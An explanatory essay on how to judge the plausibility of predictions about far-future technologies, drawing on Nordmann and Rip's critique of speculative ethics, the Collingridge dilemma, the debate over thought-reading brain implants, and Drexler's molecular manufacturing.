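# Judging the plausibility of predictions about far-future technologies before acting on them

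## Which predictions about future technology deserve attention

Judging the plausibility of a predicted technology means deciding, before anyone has built it, whether the prediction is supported well enough to take seriously. Governments make this judgement when they fund research or draft rules, journalists when they choose what to report, and ethicists when they choose which moral problems to study. They can err by preparing for a technology that never arrives or by ignoring one that does.

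In *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), a commentary on nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann and the science and technology policy scholar Arie Rip wrote that ethicists, policymakers, journalists and even the scientists themselves cannot easily tell which predictions are "sufficiently plausible to merit some reflection and action". The problem was easy to notice in nanotechnology because the word covered two very different things.

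### Nanotechnology in practice and in its visions

Nanotechnology is the engineering of matter at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In the 2000s, laboratories and factories mostly used it to make new materials, coatings that kill bacteria, and ever smaller components for computer chips. Visionaries predicted that it would bring the next industrial revolution, with "smart dust" (tiny sensors scattered through the environment), enhanced human beings, and implants that read thoughts. The engineer Eric Drexler's version of this revolution included machines that build products molecule by molecule.

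An essay in the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004) pointed out that nanotechnology had several competing meanings, and that the choice among them would influence the ethical issues. For example, someone thinking of an antibacterial coating will ask whether the particles are toxic and where they go when they wash off, while someone thinking of a brain implant will ask about mental privacy. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, argued that writers on nanotechnology used the narrative devices of science fiction to get from what was technically possible to what they were promising. His close reading of two texts shows how writers did this, but not how common it was.

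### From one gap to another

The gap in Nordmann and Rip's title came from an earlier paper. In *'Mind the gap'*, Mnyusiwalla, Daar and Singer (2003) reviewed the literature, government funding and policy documents on nanotechnology and found plenty of money but very little serious research on its ethical, legal and social implications. They feared that the gap between fast-moving science and lagging ethics could derail the whole field. Nordmann and Rip summarise the specific threat as a moratorium on the use of nanomaterials.

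Six years later the shortage had gone. Nordmann and Rip counted a dedicated journal, at least ten monographs and collections, and more than a hundred papers and reports. They complained that too much of the new work dealt with devices such as thought-reading implants, and too little with the incremental developments already under way. They called this "speculative ethics", meaning moral debate that treats a merely possible technology as if it were on its way. Typically, an "if" clause introduces a possibility, and a "then" clause presents the consequences as certain and urgent.

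Their explanation is partly about incentives. A philosopher who examines the ethics of a predicted device lends some credibility to the prediction, so the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for ethical scrutiny. Philosophers have always liked thought experiments, and a dramatic scenario makes a better one than an ordinary product such as a coating, so neither group had much reason to ask whether the device would work.

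Nordmann and Rip therefore call for "reality checks", and their discussion of medical diagnosis provides an example. Promoters of nanomedicine said that it would bring new diagnostic powers, and ethicists worried about patients who would learn of diseases that no doctor could treat. Nordmann and Rip pointed out that more measurements do not improve diagnosis until someone has established a causal link between the thing measured and the disease. The slow progress in linking genetic data to illness suggested that such links would be hard to find. The ethicists' worry assumed a capability that depended on a different and slower science. One can check almost any forecast in the same way, by listing the other fields it relies on and asking whether they are advancing at the same speed.

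The editors of a 2007 collection on nanoethics argued that even remote scenarios deserved consideration if they were disruptive enough, because raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the opportunity cost, since attention, money or time spent on one concern can't go to another. While ethicists discussed mind-reading, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that uses implanted electrodes and can also alter a patient's mood or even personality. They also gave little attention to remote patient monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

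The reply is right in principle, but Nordmann and Rip did not measure the loss, and claims about one of their examples, deep-brain stimulation, have since been questioned. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) responded to other researchers who doubted that ethicists had good evidence that the treatment changes personality. Their subtitle refers to deflating the bubble without bursting it. Claims about existing technologies can therefore be inflated too, and they still need checking when attention moves to the present.

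### Possible, feasible, plausible, probable

Much confusion about forecasts comes from people using one word for several grades of possibility. Nordmann's *(Im)Plausibility²* arranges these grades in a series, each adding a condition to the one before.

| Grade | Added condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | Involves no contradiction | A perpetual-motion machine passes; a circle with corners fails |
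| Physically possible | Breaks no law of nature | A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan passes; perpetual motion fails |
| Technically possible | Lies within human capability and the planet's conditions | A hydrogen economy passes; the mountain of gold fails |
| Feasible | Serves its purpose and fits existing infrastructure, money, time, law and social acceptance | A tunnel under the Atlantic fails |
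| Plausible | Is easy enough to imagine that its arrival would not greatly surprise us | Horse-drawn public transport is feasible but fails today |
| Probable | Has a likelihood high enough for people to expect it | A substantial risk, which warrants preventive measures |

The distinction between physical possibility and technical feasibility matters most in arguments about distant technology. The mountain of gold contradicts no law of nature, but nobody could build it. In the everyday sense, a technology is feasible if people could build it with means they have or can reach, which spans the third and fourth rows of the table. People will disagree about where feasibility begins, and Nordmann concedes that it is contentious in any concrete case. He says that the hydrogen economy is not feasible as long as producing hydrogen takes more energy than it gives back, but that is true of any way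 of storing energy, including batteries, which people build in great numbers.

Calling a prediction plausible means that it deserves a hearing, whether or not anyone can work out its probability. Nordmann thinks that an implausible prediction does not earn a hearing just because the disaster it describes would be large. Risk analysts commonly multiply the probability of a harm by its size, so a tiny chance of a huge loss can count for as much as a large chance of a modest one. Nordmann's counterexample is the suggestion that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. He grants that this is possible but considers it implausible and not worth sustained discussion. Many readers will agree about the collider, but people who worry about catastrophes will want a rule for deciding when a chance is too small for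 the stakes to count, and he does not give one.

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence for it to count as "occurrable", but *Understanding "plausibility"* (2019) finds no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it.

Forecasts can require two judgements of plausibility, a problem Nordmann calls plausibility squared. For example, someone might claim that, in a world where machines can read minds, the police would arrest people before they commit crimes. The arrests are easy to believe in given such a world, but that does not show that our world will become like it. Nordmann doubts that experts can settle such double judgements. He proposes that they either treat the world as imaginary and ask whether it is desirable, or limit the claim to what follows from trends visible now. This strict rule would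 exclude most forecasts of radical change, including any that later came true.

Acting on a prediction also requires more justification than reflecting on it. Suppose someone proposes cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. A government needs only to find the idea plausible to commission a study of it, and Nordmann adds that those who write the study, by taking the option seriously, assume the burden of showing that it is plausible. A government that wants to deploy or ban the technique needs much more, because its decision binds other people and may be hard to undo. The standard for reflection can be lower, but the argument about opportunity cost shows that it cannot be zero.

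### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until a technology exists, instead of judging predictions about it, can make its harmful effects harder to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, raised this standard objection to waiting in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid harmful effects, people must know about them while they can still change the technology. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains why these two conditions seldom hold together. Early on, people can steer a technology but know too little about its consequences to justify doing so. By the time they can see the consequences, control has become slow and expensive.

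Collingridge used the motor car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted how cars would affect the air or social life. By the time he wrote, the harms were well known, but so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was a hopeless remedy. He recommended making decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily, and keeping several technical options open so that society does not depend on any one of them. Genus and Stirling observe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma: making rules flexible enough to change as knowledge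 grows, and trying early on to predict the different futures that a technology might bring.

Croy raises a serious difficulty for the first of these. Flexibility costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have decided how much to spend on monitoring it. Croy concludes that the remedy requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge denied we have, and that we do have it for most technologies. For example, the effects of electric cars were much easier to foresee in 1990 than those of petrol cars were in 1908. If Croy is right, as he seems to be, making decisions easy to correct reduces the harm from a bad forecast, but planners still have to judge forecasts.

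Experience since 1980 also suggests that the dilemma is less serious than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of managing environmental and safety risks and finds considerable success, especially where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism. For example, chemists know what a new factory's waste will do in a river, even though the process that produces it may be hard to understand. Control has been harder where the mechanism was new, where the harm depended on how people and politicians responded, or where the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. Predictions about the far future tend to involve at least one of these difficulties, so this record only partly applies to them.

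### Two ways of being wrong

Acting on a danger that doesn't exist is a false positive, and ignoring a real one is a false negative. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments act on false positives. They collected 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as needless regulation, and checked each against the scientific evidence. Only four were false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures against saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the evidence remained unsettled. The four false alarms mainly cost money, although the swine flu measures also led to some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks.

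Ignoring warnings has often done more harm. The European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that many experts warned about leaded petrol in 1925, when companies were first marketing it widely in the United States, and that the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Croy lists lead in petrol as a harm that was unforeseeable in 1908, but people did foresee it early in the product's life. The European Environment Agency suggests that such delays generally happen because the costs of prevention are tangible, usually immediate, and fall on identifiable parties, while the costs of doing nothing are spread thinly and arrive late.

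Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution. The evidence for far-future technology is weaker than their conclusion suggests. The agency's 2001 volume contained only false negatives, so the two sets of cases do not show how often either error occurs. Hansen and Tickner also counted an alarm only if a government had regulated in response. They would not have counted a hundred papers on thought-reading implants if no regulation followed, yet Nordmann and Rip were complaining about that kind of wasted attention.

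Nordmann and Rip also remarked that hardly any institution holds people to account for what they say about a coming technology. Doing so requires a record of exactly what someone claimed and by when it was to happen, what evidence they had at the time, what anyone did about it (such as writing papers, spending money or passing rules), and what followed. These are the points to check in each case, beginning with the thought-reading implants.

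## The dispute over brain implants that read thoughts

A brain–computer interface picks up signals from a person's brain and turns them into instructions for a machine. By 2006, patients who could not move at all were using such interfaces to spell words on a screen. With implanted electrodes, training and concentrated effort, they managed about five letters a minute. Around the same time, ethicists and lawyers were discussing machines that would read people's minds and whether the law should protect the privacy of thoughts.

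Nordmann used this discussion as one of his examples of speculative ethics in *If and Then* (2007). The paper gives the full argument, which his commentary with Rip condensed two years later. Scholars were still responding to the paper fifteen years after it appeared. They disagree about how much attention an unlikely technology deserves and whether anyone can think usefully about a future very different from the present.

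### How the "if" disappears

Nordmann accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objects when someone shortens this conditional, so that anybody who doubts that research will conquer ageing within a relevant period becomes an accomplice to murder. A duty to support the research has then replaced the question of whether the treatment is possible. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". He quotes nobody who makes the accusation so directly. The closest is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, who said that he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

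The argument about brain implants has an extra step, machines that read minds, between a direct brain-machine interface and an invasion of privacy. Patients already had a crude interface that let them spell words by concentrating hard. This makes the argument look stronger than it is, because spelling a word that way is far from having one's mind read. The ethicists Moor and Weckert, whom Nordmann quotes, were careful about this difference. They wrote in 2004 that reading another person's thoughts might be difficult, but that capturing signs of anger or sexual arousal might be rather easy. Nordmann found less caution at a German conference of legal and data-protection experts in November 2006, where the discussion went from the most extravagant claims of neuroscience to the need for privacy protection for brain images.

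A writer can also make a prediction look sober by placing it next to wilder ones. A 2006 article in the *Guardian* predicted that in thirty years people would routinely use brain implants and memory enhancements, and defended this as the most conservative of a range of scenarios. Nordmann objects that this assessment was not based on consulting cognitive scientists or medical researchers. The range consisted of other people's predictions, so the most conservative one had no more evidence behind it than the rest.

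Charts of exponential growth have a similar effect. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years, held for decades partly because the industry used it as a timetable. Enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the curve to technology in general, and anyone who accepts the extension can read a small advance as the start of a steep rise. (Nordmann makes a related complaint about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for taking human-level AI seriously.)

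Other authors made the future look familiar by describing the past in the same terms. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan wrote that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport were all attempts to transcend our nature, which would make a brain-enhancing implant just the next such attempt. Nordmann calls this conflation. He argues that a lever or a railway adapts the world to bodies that remain weak and slow, whereas the promoters of enhancement want to remove such limits from the body itself. All the technology we know adapts the world, so its long history gives no reason to expect technology that removes the body's limits.

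The distinction is weaker than he needs. He groups vaccination with eyeglasses, although a vaccine changes the body, sometimes for many years. He foresees such counterexamples and offers to speak only of technology "known to and understood by me", which is candid but doesn't help a reader classify a new device. His point about evidence still holds, because we can't infer from the success of plumbing that a mind-reading implant will work, whether or not both count as enhancement.

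Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that many people oppose raising human intelligence only because they favour whatever already exists. As a test, they would ask such a person whether lowering intelligence would be better, and ask anyone who rejected both changes to explain why the present level is best. Nordmann replied that this reverses the burden of proof. He argued that people who want the public to act on global warming have to produce evidence of the threat, whereas here the people who decline to prepare for an unknown technology have to show that they aren't biased. His objection is fair when someone uses the test to demand preparations. It doesn't apply when someone uses the test only to consider whether greater intelligence would be good, because that question doesn't assume that an implant will provide it.

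### What Nordmann held against the argument

His simplest complaint is that we have no reason to believe a prediction that depends on a sleight of hand, however tough-minded it sounds. An author can answer this complaint by restoring the missing "if" and giving evidence for that condition.

He also calls ethical concern a scarce resource that nobody should squander on "incredible futures". In *Speculative Ethics*, the bioethicists King, Whitaker and Jones treat this as a problem of distributive justice, because philosophers who spend hours on remote technologies have less time for famine, exploitation or unequal health. Their best evidence that one topic can crowd out others comes from stem-cell research, where ethicists argued so much about the moral status of embryos that they neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. But the status of embryos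 was a current question, since researchers were destroying embryos at the time. The example therefore shows that attention is scarce, but also that a topic can take too much of it without being speculative.

The supply of attention is not fixed either. King and colleagues report that the Human Genome Project set aside five per cent of its budget for studying ethical, legal and social implications. That money came with the technology, and it seems very unlikely that the project would otherwise have given it to philosophers working on famine. The amount of other work that speculation displaces depends on what the same people and funds would have done instead.

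Nordmann's remaining complaint, the most philosophical, is that many questions about enhanced human beings are unintelligible. We can wish to play the piano better because we know what better playing is and how people achieve it, but we have no basis for saying what a better humanity would be. He wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis would start beating one another up. Enthusiasts get around this problem by treating a person as a set of functions and describing an improvement in each with a comparative, such as "smarter".

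He argues that judging the people who would result is no easier. Judging them by a fixed human nature assumes that human nature never changes, which history makes implausible. Judging them by present values is paternalistic, because people who had grown up with the technology would have values of their own. Refusing to judge them at all leaves no room for ethics.

This argument does little to weaken the worry about mind-reading, whatever its force against dreams of a new human being. The people whose privacy an implant might invade are people like us, who already want to keep some thoughts to themselves, so we can understand what they would lose.

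Nordmann contrasts all these cases with global warming. The claim that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if current trends continue has the same "if-then" form as the others. Publics and politicians examined the "if" by asking whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it. Nobody, Nordmann remarks, was calling for an ethics of life in a submerged world. The contrast is a little too neat, since governments also prepare for the "then" by raising dykes against the part of the sea-level rise that they don't expect to prevent. But they had reason to believe in the trend first, and it could continue without a scientific breakthrough.

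Nordmann proposes asking "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" instead of asking what the future will bring. For a mind-reading implant, this means asking how credible the promise is and which acknowledged problem the implant would solve. If a funding agency is already paying for research because of the promise, critics can challenge the agency now, and Nordmann thinks they can do so without deciding which imagined outcome is more plausible.

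His position is not quite consistent, because asking how credible a promise is already means judging its plausibility. In practice he wanted more such judgement, and he wanted it from scientists. *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about a meeting with him, lists among his recommendations a critical assessment of Kurzweil's thesis by historians and statisticians, and an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility.

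### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered in 2008 that the whole issue of speculation is a "red herring". In her view, ethicists should work on whatever does most to maximise what is valuable, and need not concentrate on current issues or the ones most likely to arise.

King and colleagues summarise Roache's reasoning before criticising it. She argues that some future possibilities could do great harm or great good, and that people need ethical analysis to tell which to avoid and which to pursue. This analysis should be done in advance, because otherwise science would develop without moral guidance and ethicists would only deal with the consequences. Her examples include selecting embryos to avoid genetic disorders and capturing carbon to limit global warming. In both cases, somebody had to imagine and evaluate a solution before it existed. King and colleagues reply that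 genetic disorders and global warming were current problems, which Nordmann would have allowed ethicists to study, but they grant that choosing among possible solutions required speculation.

They also find a gap in Roache's argument. Its premise is that *some* unlikely possibilities deserve attention, and they say that ethicists could find out which ones only by evaluating all of them. But ethicists can sort possibilities roughly without evaluating each one fully, just as an emergency nurse decides who should see a doctor first without fully examining every patient. Such sorting still relies on first impressions of what is plausible, which Nordmann distrusted.

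Roache's most persuasive example is a child trapped in a cave. Rescuers will probably not find the child alive, yet most people would be horrified if the authorities called off the search for that reason. King and colleagues change the story so that several children are lost in several caves and there are too few rescuers. It then seems reasonable to search first where the chance of success is greatest. Their version shows that probability matters when the stakes are equal, but Roache's point was about unequal stakes. Suppose one cave holds a single child with an even chance of rescue, and another holds twenty children who will all be saved or all be lost, with a one-in-ten chance of success. Searching the first cave would save half a life on average and searching the second would save two, and many people would send the rescuers to the second.

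Antibiotic resistance is a weaker example for her. She described bacteria that resist every antibiotic as a future problem that a strict preference for current issues would exclude. King and colleagues reply that resistance was already killing people. They cite a report that a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus* raised mortality by 33 per cent in two influenza seasons between 2003 and 2007. An alternative to antibiotics would help patients with resistant infections now and would also help if bacteria came to resist every antibiotic, so a focus on the present need not be short-sighted.

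Roache's position is easier to test as a piece of arithmetic. The following rule is an illustration and not a formula of hers. Prepare for a possible technology if

p × L × s > C

where p is the probability that the technology arrives and does harm if nobody prepares, L is the size of the loss, s is the share of the loss that preparing would avert, and C is the cost of preparing, including the opportunity cost.

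Suppose a data-protection authority is deciding whether to draft rules against covert mind-reading. It puts the probability of harm at 2 per cent and the loss at €5 billion, and it thinks early rules would avert a tenth of the loss. The expected benefit is 0.02 × €5 billion × 0.1, or €10 million. Drafting costs €1 million in salaries and delays work on the privacy of hospital records that is worth €4 million, so the full cost is €5 million and the authority should go ahead. These figures are invented, and changing them can reverse the answer. The expected benefit equals the cost at a probability of 1 per cent. At half a per cent, the benefit falls to €2.5 million and the authority should keep working on the hospital records.

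Nobody in 2007 could have said whether the probability of covert mind-reading was 2 per cent or half a per cent. Roache is right that remoteness alone doesn't settle the matter, since a large enough loss can outweigh a low probability, and her approach has the merit of counting Nordmann's opportunity cost openly. But likelihood can't be a red herring in a rule that multiplies by it. (Whether anyone should trust the multiplication when the probability is minute is a further difficulty, which predictions of catastrophe raise more sharply.)

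The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the authority could wait until somebody demonstrates a working device and still avert 8 per cent of the loss instead of 10. Starting now then gains only the difference of 2 per cent, or about €2 million, which is less than the cost. If rules would work nearly as well later, little is lost by waiting. Early preparation is worth most where delay would make the remedy impossible, as Collingridge feared.

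Genomic medicine provides some evidence that preparing for a technology can be useful even when the predicted timetable is wrong. In a 1999 lecture Francis Collins, then head of the American genome institute, imagined a 23-year-old patient in 2010 who takes a battery of genetic tests and receives preventive drugs based on the results. King and colleagues report that genomic medicine had not reached that level by 2010. Yet they think the early ethical work was worthwhile, because it helped to produce guidelines and legislation on issues such as the use of genetic information by employers and insurers. The case favours Roache's argument, though, since genetics already had a role in health care when the project began, so it is weak evidence about technologies that still need basic discoveries.

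King and colleagues take a middle position, weighing speculative possibilities against actual and imminent ones through a rigorous scientific assessment of each, with an initial preference for the present. Their discussion of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later, shows that ethicists can't always put off judging plausibility. Someone who regards cryonics as a very long medical procedure will ask about consent and the standard of care during storage, while someone who regards it as an expensive burial will ask whether the customers are victims of fraud. Companies are already storing bodies, so these questions are about the present, but choosing between them requires judging what future medicine can do.

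### Examining the vision itself

The philosopher Armin Grunwald proposed a different solution, which was to replace speculative ethics with "explorative philosophy". He argues that ethical conclusions about a new technology depend on assumptions about the future, so somebody has to examine how much knowledge those assumptions contain. Philosophers could still discuss a remote technology, as long as the discussion helped people understand an idea and was not taken as advice about a technology that was expected to arrive.

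*Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) describes vision assessment, a practical method for analyzing the visions of the future that already circulate in a society. The analyst identifies the factual assumptions and values in a vision, and asks who promotes it, whose interests it serves and whom it leaves out. The results show what people now believe and want, and make it easier to see which parts of the vision are plausible.

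The factual part of such an assessment of brain implants as they stood in 2006 separates claims that participants in the debate tended to conflate.

| Claim | Support in 2006 | What it still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed patients can spell by concentrating | Patients were doing it, at about five letters a minute | Greater speed |
| They will communicate at the speed of speech by 2020 | Two measurements, four years apart | A reason for the growth to continue |
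| Machines can secretly detect a person's anger or arousal | A theoretical suggestion by Moor and Weckert | A working demonstration |
| Machines can read thoughts | No measured trend | An account of how to recover the content of a thought from signals |

Nordmann had little reason to disagree, since he had written in *If and Then* that an ethics attentive to present needs would begin with vision assessment, and had cited Grunwald for the idea. They differ mostly over what may come afterwards. Grunwald would let philosophers go on to explore the more remote claims, whereas Nordmann allowed this only as a thought experiment. He compared it with Descartes's evil demon, which philosophers learn from without believing in it.

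An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School, a research institute, argues that idealised examples of technology can produce theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations, and that an inquiry should become more theoretical as it has to guess more about the technology's features. On this principle, a philosopher could use an imaginary mind-reader to ask why privacy of thought matters, but someone drafting a rule on how long a clinic may keep recordings from an implant would need to know what the recordings contain. The principle is sensible but a little too absolute. A theoretical conclusion, such as that privacy of thought matters more than privacy of correspondence, should influence the practical rule once the facts are known.

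### Whether anyone can anticipate a different world

In the 2007 paper, Nordmann mostly attacked careless arguments about the future. He later argued in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that trying to anticipate a radically different future is incoherent, even when people do it carefully.

His argument depends on a distinction between two senses of the word "future". In what he calls the trivial sense, the future is a later moment in the world we already know. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers train for a child running after a ball. They know these events can happen because similar ones have happened before. In the non-trivial sense, the future is a different world, where new technology has transformed both society and the people in it. To foresee how a technology would affect those people, we would need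 to know how society will develop in the meantime, which nobody can know.

Nordmann puts rising sea levels on one side of this line and mind-reading on the other. The sea is rising now, and preparing for it means looking after the world as we know it. A machine that reads minds does not exist and would require many breakthroughs, so he considers it impossible to anticipate its consequences for privacy, as we are asked to do. He adds that trying can make people overlook what already exists. His example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. He thinks this old idea surprised policymakers because they expected the future of energy to depend on the latest science.

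Nordmann accepts that people can judge whether an imaginary world is desirable, but he wants them to stop calling it a possible future, because the label makes one option look partly decided and leaves everyone else to prepare for it. Roache had counted thought experiments as a form of speculation. Nordmann replies that someone conducting a thought experiment knows the premise is contrary to fact, whereas the speculative ethicists he criticised had blurred the line between imagined premises and facts.

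The line between the two kinds of future is hard to draw, and Nordmann's own example has features of both. If we may prepare for an event because versions of it have happened before, we may surely prepare for a new invasion of privacy. Police forces and companies have repeatedly used new ways of recording people, such as telephone taps, before the law addressed them. A device that recorded signs of anger would be another case. To think about it, we have to guess at how the device would work, but we do not need to know what a transformed humanity would be like. Nordmann's argument works much better against forecasts of how people will live after the human mind has merged with machines.

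Urueña replied that Nordmann had attacked only one of four ways of anticipating, which differ in what people do with a picture of the future. People can treat the picture as a prediction and try to reduce its uncertainty, plan how to reach or avoid the future it shows, or explore several alternatives to loosen their assumptions. The fourth way, which Urueña calls critical-hermeneutic, is to examine pictures that already exist, as in vision assessment. He thinks that Nordmann's criticisms hold against prediction, but that scholars who want to govern new technology responsibly mostly reject prediction too. Nordmann recommends vision assessment and the free imagining of alternatives, so by Urueña's broader definition he favours anticipation.

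The disagreement is partly about a word, but Urueña also addresses the dangers Nordmann described. One is treating an imagined future as a settled fact. Exploring several incompatible scenarios makes this less likely but can't prevent it entirely, because every exercise has to take something for granted. Another is distraction from the present, which he concedes is a risk whenever people set themselves a distant target. The last is that planning exercises create an illusion of control over history. Urueña thinks organisers can reduce this illusion by stressing how often events have turned out otherwise.

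He makes a reasonable case that anticipation can avoid Nordmann's traps, but he offers little evidence that it usually does. He repeatedly says that the outcome depends on how people run the exercise, and he notes that researchers have often monitored the effects on participants poorly. He also observes that scholars who join the early governance of a much-hyped technology benefit from the hype. Nordmann and Rip had already pointed out this incentive, which a better method does not remove.

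### Two measurements and a forecast for 2020

One forecast in the dispute, about brain–computer interfaces, comes from the unpublished draft minutes of a 2006 workshop, which Nordmann quotes. According to the minutes, the best systems handled 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by the time of the workshop. A bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. That was still far too slow for effective communication, but the forecast was that, at a similar rate of progress, the speed might be similar to that of natural speech by 2020.

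Readers could have checked this at the time with simple arithmetic. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, or 8 bits a letter. At 150 words a minute and five letters a word, ignoring spaces, speech comes to 150 × 5 × 8 = 6,000 bits a minute, which is 150 times the 2006 speed.

"A similar rate of progress" can mean two things. If the speed keeps growing twentyfold every four years, the patients would reach the speed of speech in 4 × ln(150) ÷ ln(20), or about 6.7 years, around 2013. If the speed instead keeps rising by 38 bits every four years, or 9.5 bits a year, the remaining 5,960 bits would take about 627 years. The same two measurements are consistent with both estimates, because an exponential curve and a straight line can each pass through any two rising points.

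Neither calculation gives 2020. Arrival in that year would have required the speed to grow by about 43 per cent annually, doubling roughly every two years. That is much slower than the doubling every eleven months that patients had just experienced, but it matches the usual statement of Moore's law. Nordmann suspected that the minutes implicitly used Moore's law as the standard. The arithmetic fits his suspicion, but the passage he quotes contains no derivation, so the match could be a coincidence.

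The forecast depends more on the choice of curve than on the other assumptions. Choosing one of 26 equally likely letters takes only about 4.7 bits. Using that figure makes the exponential date less than a year earlier, about 2012, and shortens the linear wait to roughly 370 years. Nordmann attributes the twentyfold gain to implanted electrodes, patient training and software. A patient's skill presumably levels off with practice, whereas better electrodes or software might keep helping for much longer. Without knowing how much each had contributed, nobody in 2006 had grounds for choosing a curve, and an honest forecast would have given a very wide range of dates.

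Nordmann's deeper objection was that no trend led from spelling by concentration to the communication of thoughts. A thought has content, he argued, and some promising theories hold that meanings exist only between people, in which case no one will find a thought inside a single brain. This is a good reason to doubt that faster spelling would turn into mind-reading, but a much weaker reason to doubt the forecast about speed. A patient trying to say a word produces signals, and a device might learn to match those signals with the word even if no one has settled what a thought is. A device that did this at the speed of speech would justify the workshop's hopes for its patients, but it wouldn't show whether a machine could read the mind of someone who wasn't trying to communicate.

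In a footnote, he himself predicted that gloves that track hand movements would reach the market long before anyone could consider getting a useful brain implant, and that implants for enhancement looked economically "doomed from the start". This reasoning is good for healthy customers. Someone who can already talk and type would need brain surgery to get an implant, and would gain nothing from it until it outperformed their mouth and hands. But for a person who cannot move or speak, an implant that produces even five letters a minute may be the only way to say anything. Progress for such patients can continue for a long time without creating a market among the healthy, so it is poor evidence that enhancement is coming, and the lack of a consumer market would be poor evidence that the technology had failed.

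Considering the patients also makes the privacy question easier than the dispute suggests. Anyone who stores the signals from an implanted electrode already holds data from inside a person's head, and that person may be unable to object aloud. In 2007 Nordmann could have accepted the question of who may keep these recordings, and for what purposes, as a present problem. Rules on this would also give some protection if machines could later extract more from the same signals, which is the kind of benefit Roache wanted ethicists to look for. The case for such rules doesn't depend on the 2020 forecast or on any probability of mind-reading. A ban on mind-reading machines would depend on whether they were feasible and how to define what they do, and in 2007 nobody could settle either question.

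## Judging molecular manufacturing from calculations

Nobody in 2006 could explain how a machine would recover a thought from brain signals, but advocates of molecular manufacturing had hundreds of pages of designs and calculations for their technology. Nobody could build it, so the question was how far calculation alone can make a prediction plausible.

Molecular manufacturing means making products with machines that bring reactive molecules together at chosen places. A chemist normally mixes molecules in a liquid, where they collide at random, and relies on their shapes and charges to produce the right bonds. The machines would instead carry each molecule and press it into place on the growing product. Drexler (1981) argued in *Molecular engineering* that once people could design proteins, they could use those proteins to build machinery that positions reactive groups with atomic precision.

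In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called such machines assemblers. They were supposed to make perfectly precise products without pollution, bring something close to immortality, and allow people to settle the solar system (Baum, 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). Drexler also warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. He made the technical case in his doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which became the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The book describes a factory that could fit on a desk. Conveyors and positioning devices inside it would join molecules into small parts, and small parts into larger ones, to make an object that a person can hold.

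*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists the performance Drexler calculated. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second. The factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours, and production equipment could double itself in about the same time. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each operation places one atom, a device places 10¹⁰ atoms in 10,000 seconds, so the factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. If it doubled every 10,000 seconds, a kilogram of factory would grow to a thousand tonnes in a little over two days.

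### Exploratory engineering

Drexler's method, exploratory engineering, is to design devices using known physics before anyone has the tools to build them. In *Nanosystems* he calls it theoretical applied science. An exploratory engineer claims that a certain kind of device is possible and would reach at least a certain level of performance, but doesn't predict whether or when anyone will build it.

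Because the claim is about a minimum, cautious assumptions can partly make up for missing knowledge. An engineer can show that a bridge will carry ten tonnes without knowing the load at which it would collapse. She can assume weaker steel than she expects to get, and if she still calculates that the bridge can carry twenty tonnes, moderate errors in her figures won't matter. Drexler similarly analysed a computer made of sliding rods because they were easier to model than electronic circuits, though the circuits would probably be faster.

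A safety margin covers errors in the quantities the engineer thought of, but not kinds of failure she overlooked. Even a design that would work if it existed may be one that nobody can make. According to Soft Machines, Nordmann wanted scientists to have the courage to publicly point out this gap between the physically possible and the technically feasible.

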